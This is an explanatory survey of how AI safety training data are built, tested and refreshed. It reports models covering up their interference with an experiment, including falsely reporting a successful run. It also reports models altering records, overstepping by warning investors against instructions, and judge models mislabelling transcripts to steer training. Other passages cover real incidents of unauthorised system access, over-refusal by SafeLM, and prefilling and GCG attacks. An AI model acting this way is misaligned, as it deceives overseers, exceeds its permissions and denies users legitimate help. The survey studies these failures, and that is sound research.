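- An agent at an AI company finds that a published safety result looks false, and the leadership tells it to drop the matter. A failure is sending confidential information outside the company.

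| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered the founder's records | Disclosed confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Most models that interfered with the experiment disclosed this to the team, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 19 cases. In one, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported a successful run.

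These numbers can't be used to rank the models. The researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until particular models failed, so another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find a scenario in which it fails. Twenty runs is also so few that a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs of the first scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced text saying that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

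The failures do show that a collection of refusals to obviously harmful requests doesn't teach a model what to do when it discovers a problem halfway through a task. In the founder's case, some models were too obedient. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a file and refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it overstepped by warning investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic favour openly declining to continue. An agent could learn this from demonstrations in which it finds a problem partway through a task, objects, and then does nothing more.

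The fourth failure concerns the models that select training data. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the models were instead told that "compliant" transcripts would be used in this way, their error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The judges evidently chose labels partly for their effect on training. Models from other developers did this much less, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models seem particularly inclined to act on.

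Anthropic's pipeline depends on Claude to write, review and filter examples, so this kind of bias could affect the data unnoticed. Not telling the judge how its labels will be used only partly helps, since Mythos Preview still made errors 27.8% of the time without that warning. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" worked better, cutting the model's errors to 6.7% even with the warning, but the model then often declined to give a label. Neither study tests whether the bias comes from training that teaches models to reason about ethics.

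Milder failures have occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. In more serious incidents in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

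### Refusals and permission in computer-use agents

Submitting a form too early is a predictable mistake for a browser agent, and a developer can write examples specifically to prevent it. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this for a family of small browser agents. GPT-5.4 carried out most of the tasks the models learned from, while another model played the user.

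Safety and instruction-following examples together make up 2,000 to 4,000 of the nearly 2 million training samples, or 0.1%. The researchers chose the proportions to maximise success on browser tasks without losing skills such as finding the right button. They don't mention safety as a criterion.

Refusals are less scarce than the percentage suggests, because each step of a task counts as a separate sample. A refusal may take one step, while booking a hotel takes many. If the average task took 20 steps and all 2,000 to 4,000 samples were refusals, refusals would make up roughly 2% to 5% of tasks. That is close to the share of safety data that Bianchi and colleagues found effective for chat models.

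Fara-1.5's refusal data are of two kinds. Some examples pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, which teaches the model to recognise and decline impossible requests rather than harmful ones. The rest come from the harmful tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals, a benchmark the team had built earlier. A language model rewrote each task with new wording and context so that Fara-1.5 wouldn't just memorise phrases.

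All three sizes of Fara-1.5 refuse all 111 tasks in the benchmark, but the training examples came from those same tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how the models would handle other kinds of harm. Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale with Sonnet 4.5.

Fara-1.5 learns most of its caution from the main data. The team defines a critical point as a step at which the agent should consult the user before acting, and classifies tasks by whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, given all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal information. This gives eight combinations, and the team wrote down the correct behaviour for each. For example, if a user asks for a standard room from 20 to 25 December, the agent should fill in the dates, ask for whatever is missing, and get permission before submitting. If the user has already provided everything and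 said to submit, it should go ahead.

An automated check discards any run in which the agent passes a critical point without approval, so the remaining examples teach Fara-1.5 when to stop as well as how to book a room. Its predecessor always stopped before an irreversible action, which is safe but less useful. Fara-1.5 has to judge when it needs to stop, and Awadallah and colleagues report that it stops about as reliably as its predecessor.

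Complete coverage is possible here because there are only eight combinations. For ordinary browsing tasks, the team varies the website, difficulty, phrasing and other features, and uses a coverage tracker to count how often each value of a feature occurs. A safety team could use the same tool to find categories with too few examples, though it would count only the features someone had listed.

### Safety training and the first words of a response

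Models can also fail to generalise from the beginning of a response to the rest of it. The first token matters so much to safety partly because fine-tuning has the strongest effect on words the model gives a low probability, and in a refusal those come mostly at the start. If the model gives the opening word a probability of 0.02, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's logit, $p - 1$, is −0.98. After "I can't help with", any model is likely to predict a word like "that". If it gives the next word a probability of 0.97, the slope is only −0.03.

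Training mostly changes the opening of a response. The model may learn how to begin a refusal without learning to stop once an answer has started to go wrong, because the demonstrations contain no such answers. This matters more in long tasks, where the reason to stop may appear only after several reasonable steps.

Later work suggests that the problem depends on how developers write and use the examples. Refusals that open with a specific reason, like Kim and Kim's, give the model no stock phrase to rely on. With deliberative alignment, the model reasons first, so its decision no longer depends on one or two words, although Pathmanathan and Huang found that some of the old behaviour remains. Reinforcement learning can also help, because a scorer that evaluates the whole response can penalise a harmful passage anywhere in it.

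Annotators could also write the missing examples. They would write a bad opening for each response, then continue it by stating the problem and changing course. The developer would need to exclude the bad opening from the loss, or the model would learn to produce it.

### Gaps between languages

Many safety collections are mostly in English, and it isn't obvious how well their lessons carry over to other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five developers in 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages and collected ten responses to each request, 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe and agreed with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample.

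A raw failure rate doesn't show why a model failed, so the researchers adapted a method from educational testing. They modelled the chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language. $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A developer could respond to a low $\delta_{jL}$ by adding more examples in that language, whereas a high $\tau_{iL}$ is a reason to examine that one prompt more closely.

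The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, depending on the configuration. GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, responding unsafely to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that only 2.2% of Grok's safe responses were safe because it hadn't understood the question.

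Contrary to the expected pattern, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. Of these, 16 are versions of Grok and four are a single DeepSeek model at different settings. The result is therefore better evidence that the safety gap between languages depends on the developer's training than that English is usually the weakest language.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. The largest prompt-specific gaps tended to occur on prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons. Models also gave less consistent answers in languages with less training text, so a developer that tests each prompt only once could easily miss a failure.

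The study's results on kinds of harm are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others, and that a single underlying trait explains most of the differences between models. If this is because refusals generalise, a developer may not need many examples in every category. But the study compared finished models, and a developer that collects refusals about weapons probably also collects them about theft, so the same correlation could appear even if nothing learned in one category carried over to another.

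Refusal is also only one part of safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and contextual harm. The two studies are compatible because the prompts used to compare languages test only whether a model avoids helping with harmful requests. A model that refuses strictly could still miss the warning signs in the message from the man giving away his dog.

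Testing the same requests in every language allows a fair comparison, but it misses dangers specific to one place. A Swahili translation of a question about American prescription drugs won't show whether a model recognises a scam common in Kenya. Some prompts for a Kenyan service would have to come from people who live in Kenya.

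## Safety demonstrations in pretraining and midtraining

A developer can afford to commission prompts from people in Kenya for fine-tuning, because a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves. Pretraining needs far more text. A set of 3,000 demonstrations averaging 250 tokens each contains 750,000 tokens, or 0.00015% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Filling 1% of that corpus would take 5 billion tokens, or 20 million such demonstrations. If each took half an hour to write, they would cost $450 million at Mercor's rate of $45 an hour.

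The developer could repeat the 3,000 demonstrations instead, but the model would see each one about 6,700 times and would probably memorise the wording long before training ended. Midtraining uses fewer tokens, but filling one per cent of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens would take 4 million demonstrations, which is still too many to write.

Human writing mostly enters pretraining and midtraining indirectly. People can write rules for a model to follow when it generates text, label a sample that trains a classifier, or write seeds, which are short texts that a model expands into many documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started from essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Claude Opus 4.5 turned these into questions, and for each question other models wrote about 2,800 documents of roughly 740 tokens showing an AI behaving well.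 At that rate, 3,000 human-written demonstrations would grow to about 6 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the corpus, and each careless demonstration would produce 2,800 careless documents.

Models wrote almost all the safety text in the experiments below, and none of the experiments compares it with text that people wrote.

### Scoring and rewriting the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety into the pretraining data of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 600 billion tokens, including educational web pages, mathematics and code.

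The team first needed to find the harmful text. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used these scores to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus. Another model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored the same text, and the team kept the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. Taking the higher score also produces more false alarms. One model the team tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

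GPT-4 probably labelled the classifier's 10,000 training examples. The abstract credits it with the labels, and the detailed account of the method supports this, but the section on scoring describes the examples as "expert-annotated". People did score some examples for comparison.

Llama 3.1 8B took text that scored 1 to 3 and rewrote it in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context and warnings. This produced over 100 billion tokens. In one published example, Llama turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The published opening of the conversation doesn't mention Duluth or the year, although the team wanted the rewriting to preserve the facts.

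The team turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses. These dialogues are the study's closest equivalent to ordinary safety demonstrations. Under guidelines similar to those for Meta's annotators, the assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, says it can't help, explains why, offers an alternative where possible and stays respectful. Llama then rewrote the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which the team calls moral education data.

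Finally, the team trained on harmful text with a warning tag scattered through it, at 5% of the token positions. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned to expect it near harmful content. A matching procedure, Safe Beam Search, uses this when the model writes:

1. The software keeps several candidate continuations of the response.
2. For each one, it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next.
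3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the likeliest of the rest.

### What each kind of data contributed

The researchers gave all their models similar instruction tuning, which included refusals, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind can weaken refusals, as the DataRx experiments also found. The paper describes the attack success rates of both SafeLM and the model pretrained on unmodified text as near zero before the mathematics fine-tuning. Afterwards, the rates were 8.4% for SafeLM and 38.8% for the other model. A developer who tested only before this fine-tuning would have seen almost no benefit from SafeLM's pretraining data.

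The team also added the kinds of data one at a time. Every figure in this table comes from after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never saw unsafe content and so couldn't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, refusal dialogues lowered the failure rate by 8.5 percentage points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the additions may also have affected these figures, since each one had fewer failures left to fix.

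The tags helped more than either. When the team introduced them only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the tags apparently needed to be in the pretraining data.

General ability barely changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% after training on unmodified text and 42.9% after training on the rewritten text, refusal data and moral education data.

The evidence on over-refusal is less reassuring. The paper's introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section finds none on 300 harmless prompts from PHTest. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM independently and found severe over-refusal. The model refused to write an advertisement for nappies, and it refused to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate for the trip.

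On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13%, compared with 27% for a conventionally trained model. The gap was smaller on 300 everyday requests, where SafeLM was helpful 89% of the time and the other model 94%. The two models had different instruction-tuning data, which may account for some of the difference.

### When to introduce the safety data

SafeLM's training used the safety data from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), from the same group, asked whether a later start would work better. They kept SafeLM's model size, data sources and budget of 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the beginning, while two others first trained on safe text alone, one for 20% of the tokens and the other for 60%. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

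The best starting point depended on how the model generated its responses. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start worked best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe right after pretraining, which supports the earlier finding that filtering alone can backfire.

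With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning of training usually worked best. The search relies on the model's predictions of the tag, and a model that has seen the tag throughout training probably predicts it more reliably. Starting earlier also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, especially with tags.

The one exception came when Sam and colleagues used GCG, an automated attack that searches for odd-looking text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, starting at 20% or 60% made Safe Beam Search much more robust than starting at the beginning. Timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

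A later start also means less safety data. The 20% start leaves 480 billion tokens of training with the safety data in the mixture, and the 60% start leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer, which they take as evidence that timing matters separately from amount. That doesn't quite follow, because the middle options could still come out best if there were an ideal amount of safety data and timing made no difference. A clearer test would fix the amount at, say, 100 billion tokens and place them early for one model and late for another.

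Introducing safety data early had few apparent drawbacks. Average scores on general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had safety data from the beginning scored highest. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. Rewriting may preserve facts that filtering removes, although Maini and colleagues found almost no difference between unmodified and safest-only text on the same quiz. Starting earlier also led to slightly fewer refusals of ordinary requests with normal sampling, but slightly more with Safe Beam Search.

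### Safety labels at regular intervals

SafeLM's tags appear at random positions, so one may come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. Li and colleagues argue that SafeLM therefore depends on its special search procedure. In June 2026 they published an alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, which trains a model to evaluate the text it has just generated.

The team divided web pages into segments of up to about 100 words, usually without splitting a sentence. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier, labelled each segment as safe or unsafe, and the team inserted the label straight after the segment. Unsafe labels also named the type of harm and were followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learned to stop there. The team added labels in the same format to the instruction-tuning data. No person wrote or labelled any of the inserted text.

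The method teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal demonstrations often don't teach. A prefilling attack exploits this weakness by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. In one published example, the user asks how to break into a car and the attack supplies the beginning of a numbered list. The model adds a garbled sentence about plastic parts, labels it as a non-violent illegal act and stops.

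Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, adding the labels in one stage, both stages or neither. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. The last two columns show this share under GCG attacks, for two sets of requests.

| Stage with safety labels | Prefilling attack | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
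|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Most of the safety improvement came from post-training, and pretraining strengthened that effect. On their own, the pretraining labels either failed to help the finished model or made it worse. They had helped immediately after pretraining, when the model trained with labels completed 2.9% of harmful prompts in another test, compared with 9.9% for the model trained without them. Instruction tuning on ordinary responses, which contained no labels, evidently taught the model to stop producing them.

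The combined method also did best at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But larger models learned to classify harmful text much better from post-training alone, so the advantage of labelling the pretraining data may shrink further in commercial-size models. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling only the later part of the corpus might be enough. The labels didn't cause over-refusal. The model was helpful on 96% of ordinary requests, compared with 94% for the conventional model.

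The model's resistance to further fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can mix a few of its own examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin its answers with a label. With both measures, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, as when someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it themselves, the rates were 21% and 80%.

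The researchers also built a simplified setting with invented drugs and outcomes to find out why safe data doesn't guarantee a safe model. The only harmful requests in it ask which drug causes a bad outcome. The researchers removed every training sentence that went from a bad outcome to its cause, but kept those that went from cause to outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". A small model trained on the remaining sentences still gave the harmful answer in 31% of prefilling attacks, because it could reverse the facts it had learned.

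Removing every mention of bad outcomes almost eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety labels, attacks succeeded 8% of the time and accuracy was 75%. Real medical text is far messier than this, but the basic difficulty must be common. For example, a pharmacist's leaflet has to list side effects, and anyone who reads it can misuse that information.

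### Documents about AIs that behave well

Tice and colleagues tested a different idea, that a model acting as an AI assistant may behave like the AIs described in its training data. Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive models. If the idea is right, training on accounts of AIs making good choices should improve the model's behaviour.

These accounts, written by six language models, are news articles, lecture transcripts, film summaries and so on, rather than demonstrations in the strict sense. Each describes a high-stakes choice an AI faces, what the AI does, and why it rejects the alternative.

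The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the main experiment, they added the documents throughout, at about 1% of the total. They made a second version with documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third with most text about AI filtered out using a list of keywords.

To measure the effect, they used 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned answer, which goes against what the developers intend, on the 2,671 questions for which the team had generated documents.

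| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples at the very end only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

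Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. This is encouraging, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar risks, so the second set is not very different from the first. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the model with no added documents had only a weak preference for either answer.

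### How much survived post-training

Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with an AI's own loyalty. The model that had seen good examples throughout kept most of its advantage.

The midtraining-only model lost much more of the benefit. With no special instruction, its rate rose from 6.0% to 24.2%, about halfway between the rates of the model trained without the documents and the model trained with them throughout. When the prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it kept about four-fifths of the benefit. Tice and colleagues conclude that late training captures most of the gains, but after post-training this clearly holds only with that prompt.

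Another version received the same 500 million tokens of documents after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. It did better than the midtraining-only version, both before and after post-training. Because the documents were the same, concentrating them or putting them last must have helped.

Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout chose misaligned answers less often after post-training than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned a clear representation of it. The model given bad examples only in midtraining did not show this benefit, and still chose misaligned answers 45% of the time after post-training.

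Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size as the experimental models, chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time without a special instruction. Its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, chose it 8% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither was trained on Tice and colleagues' documents. Both are more capable than the experimental models, so enough conventional training may work about as well on this test as adding those documents.

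Some of the other results limit what the documents can be expected to do:

- Long stories about kind and steadfast AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped far less than documents written for the test scenarios. Tice and colleagues say that similarity to the test may be the main reason the targeted documents worked.
- General ability fell by two to four percentage points on average. For the model with good examples throughout, one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%.
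- After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every version began giving extreme answers on unrelated subjects, a problem called emergent misalignment. The good examples offered no consistent protection.

The effects survived a long round of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs.

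### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model of that size on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of bad examples and left a third alone.

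All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose aligned answers far more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

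The order did not hold in more realistic tests. The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, blackmail, and the removal of safety checks. The models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly on most of them. The model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. Both scored at least as well as the model trained without the documents.

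The agent tests checked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on good examples did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on a test that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so it learns good habits faster during reinforcement learning. This would also fit the odd result for bad examples in Tice and colleagues' study. The documents might instead have made the models better at recognising a test, a possibility the researchers didn't check.

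### What could explain the difference

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Good examples | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Mixed with ordinary text | Yes | No |
| Later training | Instructions and preferences, with some safety data | Reasoning and reinforcement learning, with no safety data |
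| Tests | Two-answer questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues never measured realistic agent behaviour, because their models were too weak to attempt it. Both teams found an effect on the questions they had in common. OpenAI's model also gave better answers to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

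A shortage of documents is a less convincing explanation, though OpenAI raises it. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that had a strong effect when Tice and colleagues added them late. The stage of training doesn't explain much by itself either, since their late documents had the largest effect before post-training.

The later training is a stronger candidate. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined it directly in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter, which is a set of rules loosely based on fairness, or pick the cheapest crew.

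The team trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Documents can therefore strongly affect a fairly large model, as long as the fine-tuning examples don't show whether to follow the charter or the lowest price.

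After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles wouldn't have noticed the change. The effect also occurred in reverse, but it was smaller. A model trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

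Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's models also went through reinforcement learning, which didn't reward them for behaving like the AIs in the documents.

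Anthropic's document training, by contrast, kept its effect through reinforcement learning, perhaps because its documents and chat examples drew on the same constitution. This comparison is only suggestive because the companies used different models, documents and tests. It would be more informative to give OpenAI's model safety training that agrees with the documents and then repeat the chat and agent tests.

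Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents about the charter can make up for missing demonstrations. They left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised a 27-billion-parameter model's only from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The gains on the two missing rules shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions.

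In a second experiment, with an invented version of Python, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on. Both settings are artificial, and the team usually trained only one model per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones the team copied. Even so, the results give a developer good reason to spend its limited budget for human writing on post-training. They also give it good reason to include at least a few examples for every rule it cares about, and to check that no other examples contradict them.

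## How safety data go out of date and are refreshed

Safety data go out of date even if they include an example for every rule and contain no contradictions. The policy changes, users ask for new things, annotators start applying the rules differently, and the model gains abilities the writers didn't anticipate. These are forms of drift, a growing mismatch between the data and what the developer needs from them. They need different repairs, so a team has to measure them separately.

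### Four kinds of drift

Policy drift happens when a developer changes its rules but keeps examples that follow the old ones. For example, curt refusals written under OpenAI's 2024 rules would have taught an outdated style by 2025. Smaller drift can occur whenever the company revises its mental health taxonomies. To measure drift, a team can draw a random sample of old examples and have annotators judge them under the current policy. If 12 of 200 violate it, an estimated 6% of the old examples do, with a plausible range of about 3.5% to 10%. In a collection of 20,000, that means roughly 700 to 2,000 bad examples, which is enough to justify a full search.

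Requests drift when users bring new subjects or new ways of asking. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that spread quickly. Chinese agencies issued urgent safety guidance about it in March 2026, when good training examples on the subject were still scarce. A team can track this kind of drift by sorting user requests into categories and comparing today's shares, $q_k$, with the shares when it planned the data, $p_k$:

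$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose direct requests fall from 60% to 40% of risky requests, disguised ones stay at 30%, and those spread over several turns rise from 10% to 30%. The distance is 0.2, so a fifth of the requests have in effect moved to another category. The formula can't detect a subject that has no category, so someone also needs to read the requests filed under "other".

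Annotators drift when they judge the same text differently from before, although the policy hasn't changed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers testing an early Anthropic assistant found smaller gaps between some of the weaker models than an earlier study had. The team mainly blamed a technical change in how the models generated text, but thought the workers' expectations might also have changed after a period of chatting with better models. A team can check for drift by including the same 100 responses in the work every few months without telling annotators. If annotators call 40 of them unsafe in January and 30 in June, the difference can't come from the responses. Comparing each person's two sets of answers then shows whether individuals changed their minds or new staff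 brought a different standard.

Finally, safety data can go out of date when the model gains new abilities. Claude 4, for example, could use tools, but its safety data had no examples of an agent using them. To find such gaps, a developer can list the model's new abilities and count the examples that involve each one. The model's answers can also improve, so a demonstration that was better than the model's own answer one year may be worse the next, and training on it would then make the model worse. Reviewers can measure this by comparing old demonstrations with the current model's answers, without knowing which is which.

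### One refresh, from complaint to retest

Suppose a developer's medical clause forbids the model from naming any dose. Users complain that it won't tell them how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, even though the limit is printed on the packet.

Complaints help the team find failures, but they are a biased sample. People report answers that annoyed them, while someone pleased with a dangerous answer has no reason to write in. The team therefore also needs planned tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

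Next, the team must decide whether the policy or the data caused the failure. If the response follows the policy and is still bad, as it is here, the policy needs changing. If the response breaks the policy, the team should look for similar examples in the data. There may be none, they may show the wrong behaviour, or they may be correct but too few. The method of collection can also be at fault. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their red-teaming task, in which workers chose the *more* harmful of two responses to continue the conversation. Rewriting the policy wouldn't have helped, because the data showed the model what to avoid but very little about how to answer a difficult request thoughtfully.

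In the paracetamol case, the policy team writes a new clause that lets the model state the dose printed on the packet of a medicine sold without a prescription. The model still may not set or change a prescribed dose, and the crisis policy applies to any conversation that shows a sign of self-harm. An annotator sorts the developer's 1,000 medical demonstrations.

| Old demonstrations | Number | Under the new clause | Action |
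|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to give a packet dose | 60 | Wrong | Rewrite the response |
| Declines to change a prescribed dose | 140 | Right | Keep |
| Declines to give a packet dose to someone who may be at risk | 10 | Probably right | Ask a clinician to check |
| Other medical questions | 790 | Unaffected | Keep |

It might seem enough to leave the old examples alone and add new ones. But if the team adds $n$ correct answers and leaves the 60 refusals in place, a model that fitted these examples perfectly would still refuse a packet-dose question with probability

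$$\frac{60}{60+n}$$

With 40 new answers, the model would refuse 60% of the time. Getting this down to 5% would take 1,140 new answers. At half an hour each and Mercor's rate of $45 an hour, these would cost about $25,700, while rewriting the 60 old responses would cost $1,350. The formula is only a rough guide, because a real model also generalises from other examples. But small contradictions can have large effects, as they did in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment.

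Finding the 60 is the difficult part. If each record names the policy clause and its version, the annotator can go straight to the 210 demonstrations about doses. Without those fields, the team has to search by keyword or have a model sort the collection. A keyword search for "paracetamol" would also return the ten examples in the third row, and carelessly rewriting those ten would teach the model to give dose limits to people who may be planning an overdose.

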